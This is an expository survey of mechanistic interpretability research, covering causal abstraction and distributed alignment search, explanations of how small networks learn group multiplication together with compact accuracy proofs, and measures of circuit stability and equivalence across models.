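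The two criteria give different results because the algorithm discards the difference between D = 1 and D = 2 before it produces an output. Comparing outputs can't show whether the network made a distinction that doesn't affect them. The commuting condition compares complete states, so it requires the network to represent everything the algorithm represents, even what doesn't affect the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a perfect score on every variable as a sign that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. In this example, they have the same effect on the outputs but not on the intermediate states.

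Strictly speaking, this alignment has no score, because the formula for IIA requires value maps. Researchers can still compute one without noticing the problem, since no step makes them write down a value map. They choose a source input, copy its detector values into the network and its value of D into the algorithm, and compare the outputs.

One way to repair the example is to merge the values 1 and 2 of D, which leaves the variable "a = b?" and makes the abstraction exact. Geiger and colleagues connect such merging to a philosophical example about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Calling the detectors a measure of distance is misleading in the same way. The other way to repair it is to keep D and use network B instead. Network B's intermediate value d = (a − b)² takes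 the values 0, 1 and 4, which translate into D = 0, 1 and 2.

Requiring a value map therefore distinguishes Networks A and B, but output-based accuracy doesn't. A value map exists if every level set of the cell lies inside a level set of the high-level variable. The detectors put all 12 mismatched inputs into one level set, while D divides them into sets of 8 and 4.

Even with exact value maps, the matched algorithm can be uninformative. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that a network's input–output pairs, treated as a causal model with only two nodes, are a causal abstraction of the network. The definition doesn't require intermediate variables, so researchers have to add that requirement themselves.

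### Searching for variables in rotated coordinates

So far, each variable has occupied its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues give a simple network in which that fails. It receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the bits in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output step undoes the rotation and checks whether the bits add up to 2.

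Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and we want to replace x₁ with its value from (1, 0). The algorithm would then have two 1s and output 1. If we copy over the value of neuron y₁, the hidden state becomes (0.94, 0.94), the recovered sum is about 1.77, and the network outputs 0. A distributed interchange intervention instead rotates the state back to (0, 1), replaces the first coordinate with 1, and rotates again. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

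In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, looks for it by gradient descent, the method that also trains networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each variable gets. The remaining coordinates form a leftover subspace.
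2. Sample base and source inputs, and run the algorithm with the swapped variables to find out what the output should be.
3. Multiply the network's activation vectors by a matrix R, swap the chosen coordinates, multiply by the inverse of R, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R to make the network's output closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with new samples.
5. Measure IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in the search.

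R is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates a variable needs (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023). The original method required a manual search for that number.

The 2023 experiments found perfect alignments for two variables, one encoding whether two things are equal and the other encoding lexical entailment (as when "poodle" implies "dog"). Closer inspection showed that the entailment variable could be broken down into representations of the individual words, but the equality variable couldn't be broken down into representations of the things compared. A perfect alignment can therefore be correct and still leave out finer structure, as "a = b?" leaves out the three separate detectors in Network A.

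DAS optimises only the outputs, so the problem with D also applies to it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that DAS "mostly ignores" how the value maps are constructed. They also identify a more serious problem, which remains even if exact value maps exist.

### Matching any algorithm with a non-linear map

An orthogonal matrix can isolate a variable only if the network stores it in a linear subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave this assumption out of causal abstraction because they worry that it is too restrictive. They allow any invertible change of coordinates and treat whether a particular one is useful as an empirical question.

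Sutter and colleagues asked what follows if the alignment map, φ, can be any invertible function on each layer. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and for digital images of a fixed size.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different hidden states.
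- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in an order that respects the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem applies only to interventions that set values the network can produce from actual inputs, possibly with other such interventions already in place. Researchers normally use the same restriction.

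The 18 toy inputs illustrate how the proof works. Suppose a network solves the task and has a hidden layer with a different state for each input. We number the inputs from 1 to 18, let φ turn the hidden state for input n into a vector with n in every coordinate, and assign the first coordinate to D. An exact value map then exists, because n determines a and b and therefore |a − b|.

Next, we copy the first coordinate from input 7 into the vector for input 4, which gives a vector that starts with 7 and has 4 everywhere else. No input produces this vector, so we can choose which hidden state φ⁻¹ maps it to. We pick one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give. There are 18 × 17 = 306 of these mixed vectors, and we can choose a hidden state separately for each.

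This construction does not depend on D. If the algorithm instead copied a into a variable and compared the copy with b, we would make different choices for some of the 306 vectors and get another perfect match. The construction uses only the network's 18 correct answers and a way to reach either output, and the rest of the match comes from the map. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and requires the inputs to be countable, so that there are enough real numbers to label every state and enough unused hidden states to choose from.

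The result depends heavily on the assumption that layers lose no information. Network A violates it, since its detectors have only four different states for 18 inputs, and no invertible map can separate two inputs that share a state. D therefore has no value map there, however complicated φ is. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption if we ignore rounding. In such a network, every variable that depends on the input has an exact value map from the layer as a whole, so requiring one doesn't rule out any of these variables.

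### Experiments with trained and random networks

A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality, replacing shapes with lists of four numbers. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each and was more than 99% accurate. They trained each alignment map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 others.

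With orthogonal matrices, the algorithm that computes both equalities matched the early layers much better than the third, as in the original work. On its own, this result suggests that the network computes the equalities early and then combines them. With a non-linear map, built as a network that is invertible by design, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the equalities are computed. Even for networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80%.

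For one algorithm, which copies the first list of numbers into a variable before making any comparison, IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold, so the researchers looked for the cause of the low accuracy. Among the 1,280,000 inputs they checked, no two had the same hidden state. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training interventions with over 99% accuracy but couldn't get above 55% on the full training set. They concluded that their maps were probably too small to express the function in the proof.

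Their distance measurements suggest why it would need to be so complex. In the third layer, the closest pair of states with the same answers to both equality questions was about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest pair with different answers. The network had almost discarded the original numbers. The exact definition treats information that is almost gone the same as information the network keeps and uses, which seems to me the wrong standard for a claim about mechanism.

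The second experiment used language models on the task about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the two names appear, and uses it to choose which name to predict. Sutter and colleagues tried to align this algorithm with Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task.

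| Model | Result with the non-linear map |
|---|---|
| All sizes, random weights | Perfect IIA |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained but unable to do the task | Alignment possible, with lower IIA than at random weights |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | Near-perfect IIA with the 8-layer map, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 |

Orthogonal matrices scored close to perfect only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. Their score rose roughly with the model's accuracy but was sometimes higher, so a linear map may also learn part of the task by itself.

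The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A full abstraction requires this assumption. An invertible map has no effect when nothing is swapped, so a model that gives wrong answers in ordinary use still gives them, and the commuting condition fails. A perfect IIA on these models shows only that their outputs matched the algorithm's on the sampled swaps. Checking ordinary accuracy first would exclude these models, but not a model that solves the task by a different algorithm.

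### Restricting the maps

The proof constructs φ from the answers that the algorithm is supposed to give. Similarly, every function f is invariant under a group G_f constructed from f's own values. In both cases, a claim is informative only if we limit the permitted transformations or maps before looking at the result.

Researchers usually require maps between a network and an algorithm to be linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this choice as part of a wider question about which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. According to the paper, as of August 2025 nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. This supports linearity as a working assumption, although researchers who search mainly with linear tools are unlikely to find exceptions. Small recurrent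 networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear representations, so the assumption isn't safe for networks in general.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, because some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable. In one task, the resulting pathway let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps, but those maps made spurious pathways more likely. Earlier critics had similarly warned that swapping a subspace can change the output by activating a parallel pathway. Defenders replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and depend on the definition of causality.

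Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. They have no principled way to set this trade-off. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the property it is supposed to detect. They proposed several ways to penalise or control for complexity but did not settle on one.

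Requiring a map to generalise is a more promising restriction. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee anyone can learn such a map from limited data. Their learned maps worked on new swaps, but when they trained a map for the names task on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low.

This tests symmetry. The algorithm's variable records the order of the names, not the names themselves, so consistently renaming the people should leave the alignment intact. A map that depends on the particular names fails, even if it scored 100% before. The task determines which renamings are allowed, as it does for the relabellings of 0, 1 and 2 in the toy example, and researchers can specify them before training any map.

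## Group multiplication: three explanations of the same networks

Researchers have published three explanations of how small neural networks learn to multiply the elements of a group. Two of them contradicted each other, although both teams trained the same kind of network on the same task. The third resolved most of the conflict by identifying a symmetry of the whole computation. Its proponents tested it by using it to prove that the networks are accurate.

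### The task and the network

The network takes two elements x and y of a finite group and has to output their product xy. For example, the elements can be permutations of three objects, each written as a list of where it sends 1, 2 and 3, so 231 sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The product xy means applying y first and then x. If x = 213 and y = 132, then y leaves 1 in place and x sends it to 2. Following 2 and 3 in the same way gives xy = 231. The order matters, because yx = 312.

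These six permutations form the group S₃. Most of the experiments use S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects, which has 14,400 products.

The network has one hidden layer, often with 128 neurons. Neuron i has a number lᵢ(x) for each possible left input, a number rᵢ(y) for each possible right input, and an output weight uᵢ(z) for each possible answer. The score of answer z is

f(z | x, y) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)],

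and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. During training it sees only some of the products. It memorises these first and, much later, suddenly gets the others right too, a pattern known as grokking.

### The explanation by representations

A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). It is irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller representations. S₃ has three irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The third assigns to each permutation the 2 × 2 matrix of the rotation or reflection that moves the corners of an equilateral triangle in the same way.

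Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each answer z the score

tr ρ(xyz⁻¹),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what we get when z = xy. For the triangle matrices of S₃, it is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for the other two rotations.

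They examined one network trained on S₅ in detail. The traces for two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its scores. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, one for the sign representation and 16 (4 × 4) for the standard one. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard one, and 2 never fired. Removing the directions that encode the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing those for the separate inputs made no difference.

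These results strongly support the claim that the network uses representations, but do not explain how. A ReLU does not multiply matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out in general how the hidden layer gets from ρ(x) and ρ(y) to ρ(xy). They were also surprised by which representations the networks learned. S₅ has a second four-dimensional representation, the standard one multiplied by the sign, and over 50 training runs the networks learned it much less often than the standard one.

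### The explanation by cosets

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In S₃, the permutations 123 and 213 form a subgroup because both leave 3 in place. Multiplying a subgroup's members on the left by a fixed element gives a left coset, and multiplying them on the right gives a right coset. Each left coset of this subgroup contains the permutations that send 3 to a particular place. For example, 132 and 312 form a left coset because both send 3 to 2. Each right coset contains the permutations that send a particular object to place 3. For example, 132 and 231 form a right coset because both send 2 to 3.

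Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They proposed that each neuron tests whether the product belongs to a particular coset.

For example, a neuron can test whether the product sends 2 to 1. The permutation y sends 2 to some intermediate place, and the product sends 2 to 1 exactly when x sends that place to 1. Let the intermediate places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. The left part of the neuron is the value of the place that x sends to 1, and the right part is minus the value of the place where y sends 2. If these are the same place, the two parts cancel and the neuron does not fire. If they are different, the sum is nonzero, and the neuron fires when it is positive. So if the neuron fires, the product does not send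 2 to 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires when the first neuron's sum is negative. For S₅, Stander and colleagues describe a neuron of the same kind with five values from 4 to −4.

They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ and searched through every subgroup for the one that best fitted each neuron. For more than 99.2% of the neurons, they found a subgroup for which the neuron's values varied less within cosets than they did overall, and in most of these cases the values hardly varied within cosets at all. Removing the neurons that didn't fit any subgroup didn't change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

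Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation. They argued that a network that counts shared cosets could look as if it were computing traces, which would explain the earlier evidence. A function that is constant on cosets tends to be concentrated on particular representations, and the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the trace.

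However, their explanation leaves much of the network unspecified. Many choices of left and right values cancel on the right coset, and some nearly cancel elsewhere too, which would cause mistakes. The explanation only loosely constrains the output weights and leaves out the bias. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, since a nonzero function that is constant on cosets often combines several.

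### A set of vectors that the group permutes

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) found that both descriptions of the individual neurons were correct. Both omitted a finite set B of vectors that the representation permutes, so ρ(g) sends every vector in B to a vector in B. Wu and colleagues call this a ρ-set. For the triangle representation of S₃, B can be the three corners. For the standard representation of S₅, it can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues extracted a tetrahedron from the weights of a network trained on S₄ and an icosahedron from one trained on A₅, the even permutations of five objects.

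In their explanation, the network has a neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors in B, and all these neurons share one further vector, a. Together they compute

f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b,b′} bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′].

Because ρ(x) and ρ(y⁻¹) only permute B, we can replace b with ρ(x)b and b′ with ρ(y⁻¹)b′ without changing the sum. This gives

f(z | x, y) = −Σ_{b,b′} bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)].

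The inputs and the answer now appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z = xy. It follows that, for any group elements g and h,

f(gz | gx, y) = f(z | x, y) and f(zh | x, yh) = f(z | x, y).

Multiplying the left input by g on the left moves the score of each answer z to gz, and multiplying the right input by g on the right moves it to zg. The function is therefore equivariant in each input, or bi-equivariant. As with the rotated curve detectors in image models, the architecture does not require this symmetry, and the networks learn it approximately in training.

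The ρ-sets also connect the two earlier explanations. A neuron's left value has the form bᵀρ(x)a, so it uses only one representation. It is constant on cosets because every x that takes the same member of B to b gives the same value. Wu and colleagues prove that, conversely, any function with both properties comes from a ρ-set. For a single embedding of a single neuron, their description is therefore equivalent to the other two combined. It adds how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights, and how neurons relate to one another.

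It also suggests why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for its sign-multiplied version, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks learned it.

### Working out one product

We can follow 213 × 132 through the formula by hand. Let B consist of the triangle's corners b₁, b₂ and b₃, each at distance 1 from the centre, and choose a so that aᵀb₁ = 1, aᵀb₂ = 0 and aᵀb₃ = −1. (These values are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from a trained network.) There are nine neurons, and neuron (i, j) tests whether the product sends j to i. Their activations are:

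| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| i = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| i = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output weight bᵢᵀρ(z)bⱼ is 1 if z sends j to i and −1/2 otherwise. Because of the minus sign in the formula, neuron (i, j) subtracts its activation from the scores of the answers that send j to i and adds half of it to the others. The correct answer, 231, sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The neurons that would lower its score, (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), are all inactive, so its score is half the total activation, which is 2.

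The table compares these scores with the traces from the representation explanation.

| Answer z | 231 | 213 | 132 | 321 | 123 | 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-set formula | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Trace | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both formulas give 231 the highest score, but the trace gives the three odd permutations the same score and the ρ-set formula doesn't. The traces account for 80% of the variance in the ρ-set scores. A similar difference might account for some of the variance that Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in their trained network.

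Bi-equivariance means the other 35 products give the same six scores in a different order. So the correct answer always leads by 3/2, and checking one product is enough to show that the formula is right for all 36.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

This shortcut lets the explanation be tested by using it in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the idea for small transformers that find the largest number in a list. A program called a verifier receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, though a bad explanation can make it too low to be useful.

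Wu and colleagues' verifier works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the ρ-set formula exactly.
2. Run it on one product to find how far the correct answer leads the best wrong one. By bi-equivariance, the lead is the same for every product.
3. Use the differences between the real and idealised weights to limit how much of this lead the real network could lose on each product.
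4. Count the products for which the possible loss is smaller than the lead. The real network must get all of these right.

In the S₃ example, if every score in a real network were within 0.7 of its ideal value, the correct answer's lead of 1.5 could shrink by at most 1.4. The network would therefore be right on all 36 products, even though the verifier had run it on only one.

A high accuracy bound supports an explanation only if the explanation also saves computing time, because running the network on every product gives its exact accuracy without any explanation. With m neurons and |G| group elements, checking every product takes time proportional to m|G|³, while the verifier takes time proportional to m|G|². *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

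### The bounds

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Checking every product took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while the verifier took 0.75 seconds. The verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Its lower bounds on accuracy were near 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest, with an average of 50.4%.

Many of the networks with a bound of zero turned out not to fit the explanation. In some, the vector a differed between neurons, so the step that makes the formula bi-equivariant fails. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs (b, b′). These two problems affected 45% of the networks, and the average bound for the other 55% was 91.7%. All 100 networks had neurons that used single representations and were constant on cosets, so the earlier descriptions would not have revealed that anything was unexplained.

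A verifier based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% in every case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't refute the explanation. They had to translate it into a formal claim themselves and assume the worst wherever it left details unspecified, and some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also prove that the coset explanation would guarantee perfect accuracy under some additional conditions, but the trained networks did not closely meet them.

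The 0.75 seconds do not include the time taken to find the explanation, which required an automated search for the representations and ρ-sets. One step of the search was fragile, so the researchers ran it several times per network and kept the explanation with the best bound. The bound is still valid, but anyone who only wanted to know a network's accuracy would do better to check every product. The researchers also failed to obtain meaningful bounds on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether its answers are correct.

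### Why the interventions did not decide the question

Stander and colleagues tested their explanation by altering the networks. For example, they swapped the left and right embeddings, reversed their signs, and replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. The results matched their predictions, and they thought the improvement from using the absolute value was particularly hard to explain with representations.

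Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm.

| Alteration | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
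| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects have the same direction in both columns. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss in both, and the ρ-set formula explains why on S₅. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and the t/2 parts cancel when we sum over all the neurons. Using |t| therefore roughly doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

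An intervention test compares a few predictions of an explanation with what the network does. A wrong prediction is strong evidence against the explanation, but a correct one is weak evidence if other algorithms predict the same result. These interventions also didn't measure how much of the network the explanation covered. With a compact proof, anything the explanation omits or gets wrong can lower the bound on the network's performance, so a high bound obtained quickly is strong evidence for the explanation. A low bound is weak evidence against it, because the proof technique may be too crude. According to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a key obstacle to such proofs is that many small errors without any structure add up in the worst case.

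### Theory and experiments since then

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training produces some of this structure. They train a network on the full multiplication table, using neurons that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. For any finite group and almost any random starting point, an idealised version of training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). The neuron's two input functions and its output function each reduce to a rank-one matrix, and each matrix is proportional to a product formed from the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relationships in ReLU networks.

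The theorem explains why a neuron's values have the form bᵀρ(x)a, but it does not require the vectors b to form a finite set that the group permutes. He and colleagues also describe how the neurons combine for groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For other groups, such as S₅, the theorem covers only individual neurons.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) revives a looser version of the coset explanation. It argues that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, which do not require an exact subgroup, and that this links them to networks trained on permutations. If so, the networks in the modulo 53 experiment may have resembled the coset algorithm more than Wu and colleagues assumed, which would make the experiment a weaker control.

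*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin et al., 2026) extends the task to products of k elements. It proves that two-layer networks starting from very small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group. The number of neurons these networks need to solve the task perfectly grows exponentially with k. Deeper networks can avoid this growth by multiplying neighbouring pairs and then combining the results, which takes about log k layers.

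### When the task is not a group

The proof is short because multiplying x on the left and y on the right can turn any pair of inputs into any other. All 14,400 input pairs for S₅ therefore form a single orbit, and one check covers them all. The toy matching task has two orbits under its 24 transformations, so a proof for a network that respected all 24 would need two checks. In the task about John, Mary and the drink, changing the names relates only sentences that are otherwise identical, so a proof would still have to cover every other difference in wording.

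S₅ is a favourable case even among groups, because its smallest useful ρ-sets are small compared with the group. For A₅, 78% of the networks did not fit the explanation, mostly because they lacked neurons for some pairs.

On the other hand, multiplying permutations is relevant to many other tasks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses it to study how transformers keep track of a changing situation, such as the positions of objects as someone moves them. Any problem in a broad class of such tasks can be converted into one about permutations of five or more objects. But this doesn't imply that a network trained on one of the other tasks would learn ρ-sets.

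## When two circuits count as the same

The ρ-set formula handles every product the same way, but most tasks have no symmetry that guarantees this. A language model might add short numbers by one method and long numbers by another, and two models might reach the same answers by different methods. A definition of a circuit should therefore specify when circuits found on different inputs, or in different models, count as the same.

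### Stability across subtasks

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares circuits within a single model. A task is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct answers, and a partition divides it into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits. For each subtask s, Sun gives every edge e in the computational graph a score,

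c_s(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)],

where L measures performance on an example and E averages over the subtask. The usual next step is to keep the edges above some cut-off, but the resulting circuit can depend heavily on the cut-off. Sun keeps all the scores instead and calls them a soft circuit. This makes circuits easier to compare, although a soft circuit no longer picks out a part of the network.

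The similarity K of two soft circuits is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both put the edges in the same order of importance, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Sun then defines two properties:

- Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if K is at least α.
- A model is ε-circuit stable if the average K between two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε, even for the worst partition in a chosen collection. Likelier subtasks count for more.

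Despite its name, α-equivalence is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. If a circuit has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two others, the correlation between those two can be as low as −0.28. The stability average also includes draws that pick the same subtask twice, which count as perfect agreement. A partition into two equally likely subtasks with unrelated circuits therefore scores 0.5.

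We calculate the stability of the toy networks by dividing their 18 inputs into subtasks by the value of a. L counts wrong answers, and we ablate an edge by giving it the value from a random input in the same subtask. When a = 0, only detector m₀ can fire in Network A, so only the edges from b to m₀ and from m₀ to the output matter. When a = 1, the corresponding edges of m₁ matter instead. Each subtask uses two of the nine edges, with no overlap, so the correlation between different subtasks is −2/7. Including the one-in-three chance of drawing the same subtask twice, Network A's stability is 1/7. Network B uses the same edges for every value of a, so its stability is 1.

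Both networks are right on all 18 inputs, so low stability doesn't imply failure. It does reflect a difference in how they generalise. On the new input (7, 7, 0), Network A outputs 0 and Network B outputs 1. Sun's motivation is similar, since a model that learns a different algorithm for each input length has finite capacity and must fail beyond some length.

However, Network A's circuits for a = 0 and a = 1 are copies of each other with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. If we matched their edges under this exchange before comparing them, the correlation would be 1. Sun acknowledges that soft circuits ignore similarities between algorithms and considers this a strength, because duplicate mechanisms lengthen the description of a model and by Occam's razor we should prefer a model with fewer of them. But symmetric copies add little to the description, since one template and a list of transformations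 describe them all. The definition has to specify whether "the same circuit" means the same edges or the same edges up to a given symmetry.

### Three case studies

Sun first tested Gemma-2-2b, a language model with 2 billion parameters and over 79,000 edges, on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. At α = 0.4, the subtasks all belong to one connected group, which suggests the model uses some of the same components for all of them. At α = 0.6, they form about five groups: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and problems with a single-digit number.

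If the model used the fact that a + b = b + a, it should treat "long plus short" and "short plus long" alike. But the circuits for the two orders fell into different groups. On 1,000 problems per subtask, the model got 70% right when adding a two-digit number to a six-digit one and 47% right when the order was reversed. Accuracy also dropped between neighbouring groups, from 67% for two six-digit numbers to 22% for a six-digit number plus a seven-digit one.

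Within a group, accuracy declined more smoothly, but for numbers of equal length it still fell from 95% with one digit to 22% with eight. Sun attributes the decline to errors that compound as the model reuses simpler steps. A model can therefore apply much the same circuit to longer inputs and still fail on most of them.

The second study tested Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions. In expressions that contain only "not" and a truth value, parentheses never change the answer, yet the model used significantly different circuits with and without them. Adding parentheses lowered its accuracy by 40%. Once "and" is allowed, parentheses can change the answer. For example, not (False and False) is true, but (not False) and False is false. The circuits again differed significantly, but accuracy was about the same with and without parentheses. The same happened when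 Sun added "or".

In the third study, Sun asked Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b whether statements about sports, such as a footballer scoring a touchdown, were plausible. Sun randomly divided the dataset into five parts and compared ordinary prompts with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its reasoning first. Chain of thought significantly increased both models' circuit stability, and their accuracy also improved. However, the five parts were random samples rather than different subtasks, and Sun acknowledges that the experiment in a sense measures how much the soft circuit varies from sample to sample.

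### Whether stability predicts generalisation

The Boolean results show that stability alone cannot predict whether a model will generalise. Phi-1.5 changed circuits in all three groups of expressions, which counted as a fault in one group and as correct behaviour in the other two. Sun accepts that whether stability is desirable depends on what we know about the task. Specifically, we need to know which changes to the input should leave the computation unchanged, so we have to claim a symmetry before we can use the measure to make a prediction.

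The addition results fit the claim better, but they are correlations, and poor performance might cause low stability rather than the reverse. An edge's score is the change in performance when we remove it. If the model already fails on a subtask, removing an edge may change little, which would make the ranking of edges noisy.

Using stability to predict accuracy also has a practical problem, since computing a soft circuit requires examples from the subtask with their correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly. Stability would be more useful if circuits for short numbers could predict accuracy on longer ones better than simply extrapolating the accuracy scores. Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks and so didn't test this. Stability may still help explain failures, for example by suggesting that Gemma-2-2b lacks a common procedure for the two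 orders of addition.

### Two models with one interpretation

Comparing edges is harder between models, because a model with 12 layers and one with 32 have no edges in common. Sun and Toneva want to compare such models without first interpreting each one, which is the laborious part. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study only the small one.

An interpretation A, in their theory, is a causal model that abstracts a circuit and reproduces its output to within an error η. Now fix a network architecture and a set Π of permitted maps from its variables to those of A. An implementation of A is any way of filling in the network's computations such that some map in Π makes A an interpretation of the result. The distance between two implementations depends on how much their activations differ on the task's inputs. Two further definitions follow:

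- The interpretive distance d_interp(A₁, A₂) is the farthest that any implementation of one interpretation lies from the nearest implementation of the other. A₁ and A₂ are ε-approximately equivalent if this distance is below ε.
- The interpretive compression κ(A) is the greatest distance between two implementations of A.

Compression, κ, measures how much of the circuit an interpretation leaves unspecified. If A is the whole circuit and Π contains a single map, A has one implementation and κ is 0. If A lists only inputs and outputs and Π contains every map, any circuit with the right outputs implements A, and κ is at its maximum.

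We have to fix a level of detail before comparing two networks. Suppose we instead called them equivalent whenever some more detailed network had both as abstractions. Running Networks A and B side by side and averaging their outputs would give such a network. Sun and Toneva prove that this construction works for any two models with the same outputs, so without a fixed level of detail, equivalence would mean only that two models behave the same.

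### Estimating congruity

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by a score called congruity:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. The variants should keep the model's interpretation.
2. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second. Record whether the first model's variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the second model's variant.
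3. Do the same with the two models exchanged.
4. Repeat many times, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of "yes" answers in steps 2 and 3.

Congruity is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. To measure closeness, the algorithm tests how well a linear map that doesn't stretch vectors can predict each network's activations from the other's, and uses the worse of the two results.

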